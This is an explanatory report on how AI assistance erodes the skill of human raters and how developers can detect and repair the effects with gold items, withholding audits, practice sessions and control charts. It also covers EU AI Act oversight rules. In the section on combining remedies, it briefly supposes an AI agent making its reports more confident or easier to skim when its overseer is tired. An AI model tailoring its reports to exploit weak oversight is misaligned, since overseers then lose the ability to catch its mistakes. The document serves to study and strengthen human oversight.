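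The programmers in the AI group learned less than they would have by struggling with their own errors, but they didn't lose a skill, because they had never used the library before. The same applies to most of the students. New and experienced raters therefore face different risks. A new rater who starts work with an AI assistant may never learn to find errors alone. A rater with ten years of unassisted experience could lose some of that skill, but also has far more to draw on.

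Even people who already have a skill can do worse right after using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), online participants worked on a series of fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, that group solved 57% of those last problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The group that lost GPT-5 also skipped almost twice as many.

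Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group could meet this requirement by copying, so only six of them were excluded, compared with 43 in the other group. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI appeared and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

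Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, but the AI group had practiced less that day and may have become less willing to persist. In that group, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may not be due to how they used it. They also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so the experiment can't show how professionals would behave when errors have consequences. But a rater who moves from a morning of assisted work to a difficult unassisted item may give up early in the same way.

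Good results with AI don't show that someone can work without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. Those who had asked for help scored lower in the last phase than in the middle one, while the others scored higher because they were still improving.

### Measuring skill loss in raters

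Trattner reviews a study of a task close to rating, in which Rani and colleagues had people judge the truth of claims in conversation with an AI over four weeks. People judged more accurately with the AI's help, but their accuracy before they got help in each session didn't detectably improve. Their accuracy on new items right after using the AI declined from week to week. No group worked without AI for the four weeks, so the decline could also reflect boredom or harder items.

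Trattner proposes two measures that are easy to confuse. Tool-removal cost is the difference between people's scores with and without the AI at a given moment. The epistemic transfer effect is the difference that earlier practice makes to later unassisted work:

transfer effect = average later score after practice with AI − average later score after the comparison activity

Suppose two groups of raters each catch 74% of errors, and then one group works with AI for a month and the other without it. At the end of the month, the AI group catches 88% with the AI and 76% when it is switched off, so the tool-removal cost is 12 points. The transfer effect is measured after a delay, on new items that both groups judge without AI. Two weeks later, the AI group catches 76% and the other group 82%, so the transfer effect is −6 points.

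The 12 points aren't evidence of skill loss, because a useful tool also helps people who have lost no skill. The −6 shows that raters would have improved more without the AI, but the AI group still improved, from 74% to 76%. Detecting a loss requires comparing raters with their own starting point, so a developer should test them before giving them an assistant.

A withdrawal design for raters could work as follows:

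1. All raters judge a set of items without AI, before any of them have used the assistant.
2. The developer randomly chooses half of them to start using it. The others carry on without it for three months.
3. Both groups then judge new items of similar difficulty without AI.
4. The first group works without AI for two weeks, and both groups judge another new set.

The second group is needed because raters also change for reasons unrelated to AI use. In the Google DeepMind study, workers' unassisted accuracy rose with practice, and a before-and-after comparison would have missed any skill loss smaller than that improvement. If the AI group does worse at step 3 but catches up by step 4, it had probably fallen into a habit of looking less carefully. If it is still behind, lost skill is more likely. The developer can also offer a random half of each group a bonus for every error they catch at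 step 3. If the gap between the groups disappears among raters offered the bonus, it was mostly due to a difference in effort.

Detecting a small loss of skill takes many test items. To distinguish an error-catch rate of 80% from one of 74%, with the same chances of error as in the audits, each group needs to judge about 770 AI mistakes. If the AI is wrong on half the test items, twenty raters per group would each judge about 77 items. This would take each rater a few days, but it requires more than 1,500 different items with established answers if each rater gets a fresh set.

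### Which skills pilots lose

Airlines have long dealt with skill loss from automation. An autopilot flies most of a modern airliner's journey, but the pilots have to take over when it fails or meets conditions it can't handle. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned in a safety alert that continuous use of automated systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It encouraged airlines to promote manual flying in training and, when the crew's workload is low, on ordinary flights. The alert was advisory and didn't specify how many hours pilots should fly manually.

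Flying by hand involves both controlling the aircraft and thinking about where it is and what comes next. Casner and colleagues tested these skills separately in 2014, with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with reasoning tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

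Hand control can also decline without practice. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to van de Sande and the other letter writers, cite a 2016 study in which Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two results are compatible, because a pilot can become measurably less precise and still fly well enough to satisfy an examiner. But the second study compared different groups of pilots, who may have differed in more than recent practice.

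Studies of other skills had similar results to the simulator experiment. A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues combined studies of people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. The longer they went without practice, the more skill they lost, and after more than a year the average loss was about 1.4 standard deviations. They lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks that demand accuracy than at those that demand speed.

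Rating AI outputs is a mental task that demands accuracy, so it belongs with the skills that seem to fade fastest. But the figure of 1.4 is probably much too high for raters. Many of the people in those studies had only just learned the task and then stopped completely, whereas a rater with an AI assistant still reads outputs and makes decisions every day. Raters are more like the pilots who stayed attentive while the automation flew. If that comparison holds, how raters work during their assisted hours may protect their skills as much as any practice session does. For example, a rater who tries to find the error before opening the AI's comments is already practising.

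### Designing practice sessions

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule "deliberate AI-off practice" in routine work or in simulation. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic sessions without AI for trainees, and structured tests of competence. Neither letter cites a trial of such sessions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) proposes regular audits of doctors' unassisted competence and says the audits still need testing.

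The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that working without AI is enough by itself to preserve skill. After the doctors began using AI, they still did 648 of their 1,382 procedures, or 47%, without it. If AI caused the decline, it did so even though nearly half of their procedures amounted to practice, which is more than any developer is likely to require. The decline may not reflect a loss of skill, but if it does, practice has to involve more than switching off the AI.

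Those procedures lacked feedback. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, and neither does a rater who approves a faulty answer. Repeating a task without learning about mistakes can make them habitual. Practice sessions can solve this by using items with known answers and, after each verdict, showing raters what they missed and how they could have found it.

The timing of the help matters too. According to Shen and Tamkin, the programmers without AI did better on the quiz because they ran into errors and fixed them themselves. Trattner notes a similar pattern in research on learning, where practice that feels harder can worsen results on the day but improve them later. A rater should therefore commit to a verdict and a reason before seeing the answer, and shouldn't get hints after only a minute of difficulty.

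Practice items should exercise the skills that the AI takes over. If an assistant finds possible errors and the rater checks them, the rater gets daily practice at checking but almost none at searching, so the practice items should be whole outputs with nothing highlighted. If the assistant looks up sources, raters need to practise finding and reading sources. If it recommends a final verdict, they need to practise deciding whether a flaw is serious enough to reject an output.

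Like a gold set, a practice session should include many outputs with errors and some without. It should also include a few that raters can't judge without help, so that they practise admitting when they need help.

Teaching raters about AI's weaknesses doesn't replace practice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received a language model's suggestions with serious errors deliberately added still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial shows that the course didn't fully protect the doctors from these errors, but it can't show whether the course helped a little, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

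How often raters should practise is unknown. Skills fade gradually, which favours short sessions throughout the year over one annual course. But if the problem is a habit of inattention, a longer block might work better. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, and their performance declined, while the Norwegians worked without it for months and showed no clear loss. This only weakly suggests that longer blocks are better, because the two studies differ in many other ways. A developer could test the idea by having some raters practise for an hour a week and others for a full week every quarter.

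New raters need a different schedule because they have no skill to maintain yet. It makes sense for them to work without AI until they catch errors reliably. The mathematics experiment suggests that they could start using an assistant that gives hints earlier than one that gives verdicts, although it studied students learning algebra from a tutor, not adults learning to check an agent's work.

None of these studies assigned raters to scheduled practice and then tested their judgment, so none shows that practice preserves people's ability to judge AI outputs. Trattner's proposed trial would come close. It would randomly assign people to one of four groups: checking claims with an AI that gives its answer first, checking them with an AI that shows evidence first, checking them without AI, or not checking claims at all. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. Comparing the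 group that practiced without AI with the group that saw the AI's answer first would show whether unassisted practice leaves people better at the task. Testing whether occasional practice is enough would require a fifth group that works mostly with AI and sometimes without it.

### Live work or archived items

Practising without AI on live work gives reviewers current items with real consequences. It also saves time, because the outputs need a verdict anyway, but some of the verdicts will be worse than they would have been with AI.

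The earlier example of a before-and-after audit shows roughly how much worse. The AI was right on 90% of items, the rater alone on 80% and the rater with AI on 89%. Suppose the rater judges 50 live items as practice, and the AI is wrong on five of them. Working alone, the rater gets four of those five right, compared with 2.5 on average with the AI's help. But the rater also gets nine of the other 45 wrong, compared with three with the AI's help.

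So the 50 practice items bring six more wrong rejections and 1.5 more caught errors. If missing an error does four times as much harm as rejecting a good output, practice has no net effect on the quality of decisions. If an approved error could delete a customer's database while a wrong rejection only means running the task again, unassisted work is safer, even without counting the skill it preserves. If the AI rarely errs and raters often reject good work, assisted work leads to better decisions.

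Where AI clearly helps people catch problems, practicing without it on live cases means missing some. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, doctors practicing without AI would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 100 procedures. The true difference may be smaller. At Zhou's hospital, the rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the trials may exaggerate the benefit if using AI had already weakened the same doctors' unassisted work.

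A developer can avoid most of this drawback by having the AI judge practice items in the background. The rater works alone and records a verdict, which the software then compares with the AI's. The rater's verdict stands unless the two differ, in which case a second person reviews the item before any verdict takes effect. This is the before-and-after procedure with a delay, and it still misses mistakes that the rater and the AI share. The rater also gets immediate feedback only on disagreements, and the AI may be the one that is wrong.

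Archived items are better for practising dangerous decisions, such as whether an agent may change a live system. They can't cause harm, their answers are known, and they can include failures that a rater might otherwise see only once in several years. Airlines use simulators to practise for engine fires for the same reasons. But archived items go out of date as models change, and raters may not try as hard when they know that nothing depends on the result. Raters could use archived items to practise for rare and dangerous errors and live items to practise everyday judgment, which would follow the aviation authority's advice to practise both in training and on quiet flights.

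### When practice becomes a formality

Raters can easily meet a practice requirement without really practising. Those with a quota will hurry through sessions that don't count toward it. Some will ask a chatbot, so they get no unaided practice and their unaided skill looks better than it is. The evidence on covert AI use suggests that telling them not to will help only a little. The fraction experiments suggest a milder possibility, that people used to immediate answers will give up on hard items and guess.

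Paying raters for practice time and reducing their quota to match removes the most obvious reason to hurry. Holding some sessions in a supervised room makes it harder to use AI, and briefly discussing the most commonly missed items afterwards gives raters a reason to think about the items during practice. Developers should be careful about penalizing low scores, because raters who lose money for a poor result have more reason to cheat, and the developer then loses the information it wanted.

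To check whether practice works, a developer can compare how many errors raters catch in practice with how many they catch on unassisted items in the random audits, which they can't prepare for. Counting hours or completed sessions doesn't measure this. Both error counts should hold steady or rise. If practice scores rise while audit results fall, raters have learned the practice items or are getting help with them. A control chart of the audit results would show a slow decline earlier than a yearly review.

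If nearly everyone finds every error in a practice session, the items are too easy to maintain the skill that raters will need when the AI misses something. The simplest source of harder items is the errors that raters themselves approved with the AI's help and that somebody discovered later. In each of these cases, a person needed to do better than the AI and didn't. A rater who has forgotten the item can try it again a few months later without seeing the AI's verdict.

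## What to do when a check fails, and what the checks cost

Suppose a developer pays 50 raters to make 200 judgments each per week, 10,000 in total, with an AI assistant that suggests a verdict on every item. Gold items make up 5% of the work, and the assistant is wrong on half of them. The software withholds the assistant's verdict on another 5%. A reference panel of five experts also judges 100 of the week's items.

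If an assisted judgment takes ten minutes and an unassisted one fifteen, the checks take this much time:

| Check | Extra work each week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gold items | 500 judgments that produce no new labels | 83 |
| Withheld AI verdicts | Five more minutes on each of 500 items | 42 |
| Reference panel | 500 expert judgments | 83 |

The checks take 208 of the 1,792 hours, or about 12%. If an expert's hour costs three times as much as a rater's, they take about 19% of the budget. Adding ten anchor items and an hour of practice per rater each week would raise their share of hours to about 18%.

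### How slow detection creates suspect labels

An update now makes the assistant's comments on code more persuasive. The ten raters who review code go from catching 80% of the assistant's mistakes to catching 60%. The other 40 raters still catch 80%.

Across the whole pool, the catch rate falls only to 76%. Raters catch about 190 instead of 200 of the 250 AI mistakes among the week's gold items, and chance alone typically moves that count by about six. A cumulative-sum chart with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4 would take four to five weeks on average to raise an alarm.

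If the alarm comes at the end of the fifth week, the pool has produced 45,000 ordinary assisted labels, and the developer doesn't yet know which are affected. The code reviewers produced 9,000 of the 45,000. If the assistant is wrong on 10% of ordinary items, they missed about 360 of its mistakes instead of the usual 180.

A separate chart for the code reviewers would have raised the alarm in about two weeks, when the reviewers had produced only 3,600 suspect labels. Five such charts, one for each team of ten, would together give a false alarm about once every 34 weeks. That rate seems acceptable in return for finding the problem three weeks sooner.

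### Confirming the alarm and finding its cause

The developer should stop using new labels from the affected raters for training as soon as the alarm goes off, because pausing does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false. It can then break down the past five weeks of gold results by team, type of item and version of the assistant. If the developer compares enough groups, some group will look bad by chance, so it needs fresh results to confirm the pattern.

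For two weeks, a team could give each code reviewer 20 items a week with known correct answers and hide the assistant's verdict on half of them. That yields 100 AI mistakes with the verdict visible and 100 with it hidden, enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 80%. A few knowledgeable raters from other teams can judge the same items to check whether the items themselves are at fault.

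| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more errors only when they see the verdict | They are following the assistant | Undo the update, or ask for a verdict before showing the assistant's |
| Reviewers miss more errors with and without the verdict | Tiredness, haste or lost skill | Offer a break and a smaller quota, then practice if the problem remains |
| Reviewers catch as many errors but reject more good outputs | A stricter standard | Recalibrate against fixed examples |
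| Other raters also do badly on the same items | Harder items or a faulty answer key | Correct the gold set |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed planted errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a sensible first step while the developer investigates. But in this example the reviewers still catch 80% of errors when they can't see the verdict, so retraining them wouldn't address the cause. Moving them to other work wouldn't help much, because their replacements would use the same assistant.

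### Repairing the labels

The developer first has to decide how far back the problem goes. The control chart gives an estimate, and the date of the assistant's update gives a better one. The investigation should also cover labels from a week or two before that date, in case the update only worsened an existing problem.

Some of the code reviewers' labels are more suspect than others. If the cause was over-reliance, the developer can keep the 500 judgments they made without the assistant's verdict in those five weeks. Among the 9,000 assisted labels, reviewers can have missed an AI mistake only where they agreed with the assistant. That is about 7,900 items if they wrongly reject 7% of its correct verdicts.

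The panel could judge a random 400 of these to estimate the damage. About 18 of the 400 labels would probably be wrong, compared with nine before the update. If the panel's majority is also wrong on 6% of items, it would flag about 17 of the wrong labels and 23 correct ones. Someone therefore has to check each flagged label, for example by running the code.

Re-rating every item would take far more time. A second rater working without AI would need about 1,970 hours to judge all 7,900 items, more than the whole pool works in a week. If that rater were right 80% of the time, they would dispute roughly 1,800 labels, of which fewer than 300 would be real errors. The panel would need 18 weeks to settle the disputes at its normal pace.

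It would be quicker to re-rate only the items where the assistant was least confident, or only those where a different AI model disagrees with it. The first method would miss mistakes the assistant made confidently, and the second would miss mistakes both models made.

Discarding all 9,000 labels is quick, but it removes nearly all the code judgments from five weeks of training data. Discarding only the labels that agree with the assistant would be worse. It would leave about 1,100 labels on which the reviewers overruled the assistant, and about half of those labels would be wrong. In the remaining data, the assistant would appear to be almost never right.

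A developer who needs only an overall figure, such as the share of a model's outputs that are acceptable, can correct that figure without repairing each label. Suppose raters accepted 90% of outputs, and a re-rated sample shows that 5% of the accepted outputs were bad and 20% of the rejected ones were good. The corrected share is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. If raters' scores have shifted by a constant amount, the developer can use anchor items to estimate the shift and subtract it. Neither correction fixes over-reliance in training data, because the developer still wouldn't know which labels are wrong.

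### Deciding whether to retest a model

If no model has trained on the suspect labels and no release decision has relied on them, the developer can stop there. Otherwise it has to consider the pattern of the errors as well as their number. The 180 additional errors are only 0.4% of the 45,000 labels, but they are 2% of the assisted labels on code. They also all reward code that the assistant wrongly approved, and a reward model can learn such a consistent error.

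The developer can test the suspect labels fairly cheaply by training the reward model twice, with and without them, and comparing how the two versions score code that looks good but fails when run. The correct answers for the test items must come from the panel or from running the code, not from the reviewers who gave the suspect labels. If the version trained with those labels scores faulty code higher, the developer should retest any model trained against that version, starting with models already in use, because their users may be relying on faulty code.

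### The case for combining remedies

Mitchell and colleagues sort remedies for weak oversight into six groups. Strategic friction makes people think before they approve, for example by having them record their own view first. Decision design saves their attention for decisions that need it. For example, an agent might finish a set of related changes before asking for review, and software might check anything that requires no judgment. Behavioural monitoring includes planting errors and recording how long people spend on a review. Training includes regular work without AI. Workload and scheduling covers breaks, shifts and rotation. Role design covers who does the checking and what they are rewarded for.

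Some of the monitoring ideas are new proposals. One is to track whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. Another is to check whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim when its overseer seems tired. That could reveal an agent adapting to weak oversight, although a busy afternoon might separately tire the overseer and change the reports.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for combining several remedies because each interrupts a different part of the feedback loop between poor oversight and training. Friction keeps people engaged when they read an output, monitoring identifies careless approvals, and role design removes reasons to approve by default. They also note that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on the overseer's judgment at the moment of decision, so they can still work when that judgment is poor.

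The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a position paper that did not test the combination. The paper is also about people who oversee AI agents, often while using those agents for their own work, rather than paid raters. Remedies can also fail when only some are in place. For example, raters who must enter a first verdict under a tight quota may enter an arbitrary one. A developer could test this by randomly assigning teams to use a first verdict, a lower quota, both or neither, and comparing how many errors they catch.

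Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects on people's thinking are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that agents take actions that people must authorize, whereas search engines return results that people can evaluate, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. They also cite overseers' own reports of lost attention and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Both are weak evidence of lasting harm to raters. The colonoscopy studies don't settle that question either, so the objection may turn out to be partly right.

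Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records of the AI's work will solve the problem, but they argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues supports the point about trust: workers who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning followed more of its mistakes.

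The last objection, that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary, assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Training on human preferences can't solve the problem alone, because it relies on the same people whose judgment is in doubt. This is especially relevant to raters. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should train on approvals only if they check those approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. Gold items and reference panels serve this purpose.

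### Incentives and surveillance

In the pipeline, a careful rater spends about 33 hours on 200 assisted judgments. A rater who copies the assistant on half of them, spending a minute on each copied judgment, finishes in about 18 hours. If the developer pays per judgment, copying raises that rater's hourly pay by more than 80%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding good oversight and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

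Raters also learn from what happens when they disagree with the AI. Suppose the panel reviews only disagreements, and a rater loses pay each time the panel sides with the AI. A rater who agrees with an AI error is then never penalized, so the safest course is always to agree. The panel therefore needs to review a random sample of agreements too, and managers should treat an honest but mistaken objection as part of the job.

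A bonus for catching errors has to be balanced by a deduction for false alarms. If a rater gains b for correctly overruling the assistant and loses d for wrongly overruling it, the rater gains on average by overruling whenever the chance that the assistant is wrong exceeds d / (b + d). If the bonus is four times the deduction, this threshold is 20%. But if only gold items count, and the assistant is wrong on half of those, a rater has reason to distrust it more than its ordinary work deserves. Paying for accuracy also may not be enough, since it didn't reduce over-reliance in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

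Simple behavioural measures can prompt a closer look at a rater's work, but they make poor targets, because raters can also meet them without doing better work. The unaided rater in the earlier example disagrees with the AI on 26% of items and catches 80% of its errors. A rater who overrules the AI at random on 26% of items has the same disagreement rate but catches only 26% of its errors. Similarly, if managers watch review times, raters can leave the page open for longer.

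The more closely a developer monitors raters, the more it learns about them as employees. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the best balance between oversight and surveillance needs more study. They also mention "guardian agents", AI systems that would watch for signs of poor oversight, but someone would have to check the judgments of those systems too.

Separating roles would help with several of these problems. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers shouldn't benefit from the outputs they approve, and the same reasoning applies to whoever runs the checks. A team with a release deadline has a reason to dismiss an alarm, and a labelling company paid per label has a reason not to find faults in its labels. A separate team could keep the gold answers, choose which items people judge without AI help, and have the authority to block suspect labels. It could give managers only group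 results and keep individual ones for support and training. An outside auditor could rerun some of the checks, since even a separate team works for the developer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main rule on this subject applies to high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies that supply these systems must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on AI. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

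Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise Article 14 for requiring awareness of automation bias instead of a reduction in it. They argue that the law demands effective measures, but a provider might treat the rule as a duty to display a warning. Article 14 also places the duty on providers, although deployers, the organisations that use the system, mostly control workload, training and other causes of the bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this plausibly includes making those people aware of automation bias, but this isn't explicit in the text.

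Awareness is also hard to prove. A single wrong decision rarely shows that someone over-relied on AI, and there may be no agreed correct answer to compare it with. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might examine records such as the time spent on each decision. A random withholding audit would give those witnesses better evidence because it covers many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

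*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the rule into practical questions, such as whether the interface helps reduce automation bias and whether more than one person oversees each case. A company could answer yes to both without knowing how many of the AI's mistakes its overseers catch.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if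 their design doesn't change.

Article 14 probably doesn't cover people who rate outputs to train a model before its release. It concerns oversight of systems in use, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) likewise defines human oversight as supervising a running system. The scope rules in *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) exclude research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads that exclusion as covering post-training, the stage at which developers typically use raters' preferences.

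The boundary is less clear once a company starts using a model internally, because Apollo Research argues that the Act may then apply. The boundary also depends on what the rater is doing. Someone who approves the decisions of a high-risk system in use is overseeing it, even if the developer later trains on those approvals.

The Act may also cover training labels through its data rules for high-risk systems. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists inaccurate data labels among the risks that those rules address. The provider of a high-risk hiring tool might therefore have to show that it prepared its labels properly. This could give the provider a reason to check its raters, but it wouldn't require the provider to preserve their independent judgment. A general chatbot isn't high-risk simply because people rated its answers.

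### What developers publish

Developers have published some information about rater checks in research papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported that its labelers' preferences stayed roughly stable, and Google DeepMind published its comparison of assisted and unassisted fact-checkers. These results come from particular projects and are not regular reports on the raters used for current models.

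Broader surveys suggest that outsiders learn little about this work. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) lists data labour among the areas where most or all developers remained opaque. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, and companies were least open about training data. The same companies didn't necessarily disclose less, because the new edition added companies and made several criteria stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A company with a low score may still have rater checks, and may have described them elsewhere.

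A useful disclosure would report how often raters caught AI mistakes with and without AI help, how many mistakes each rate is based on, and when the tests were run. It would also state how many alarms the checks raised, how long the developer took to respond, and what happened to the affected labels and models. A developer could publish all of this for groups of raters without identifying anyone, and keep the gold items secret.
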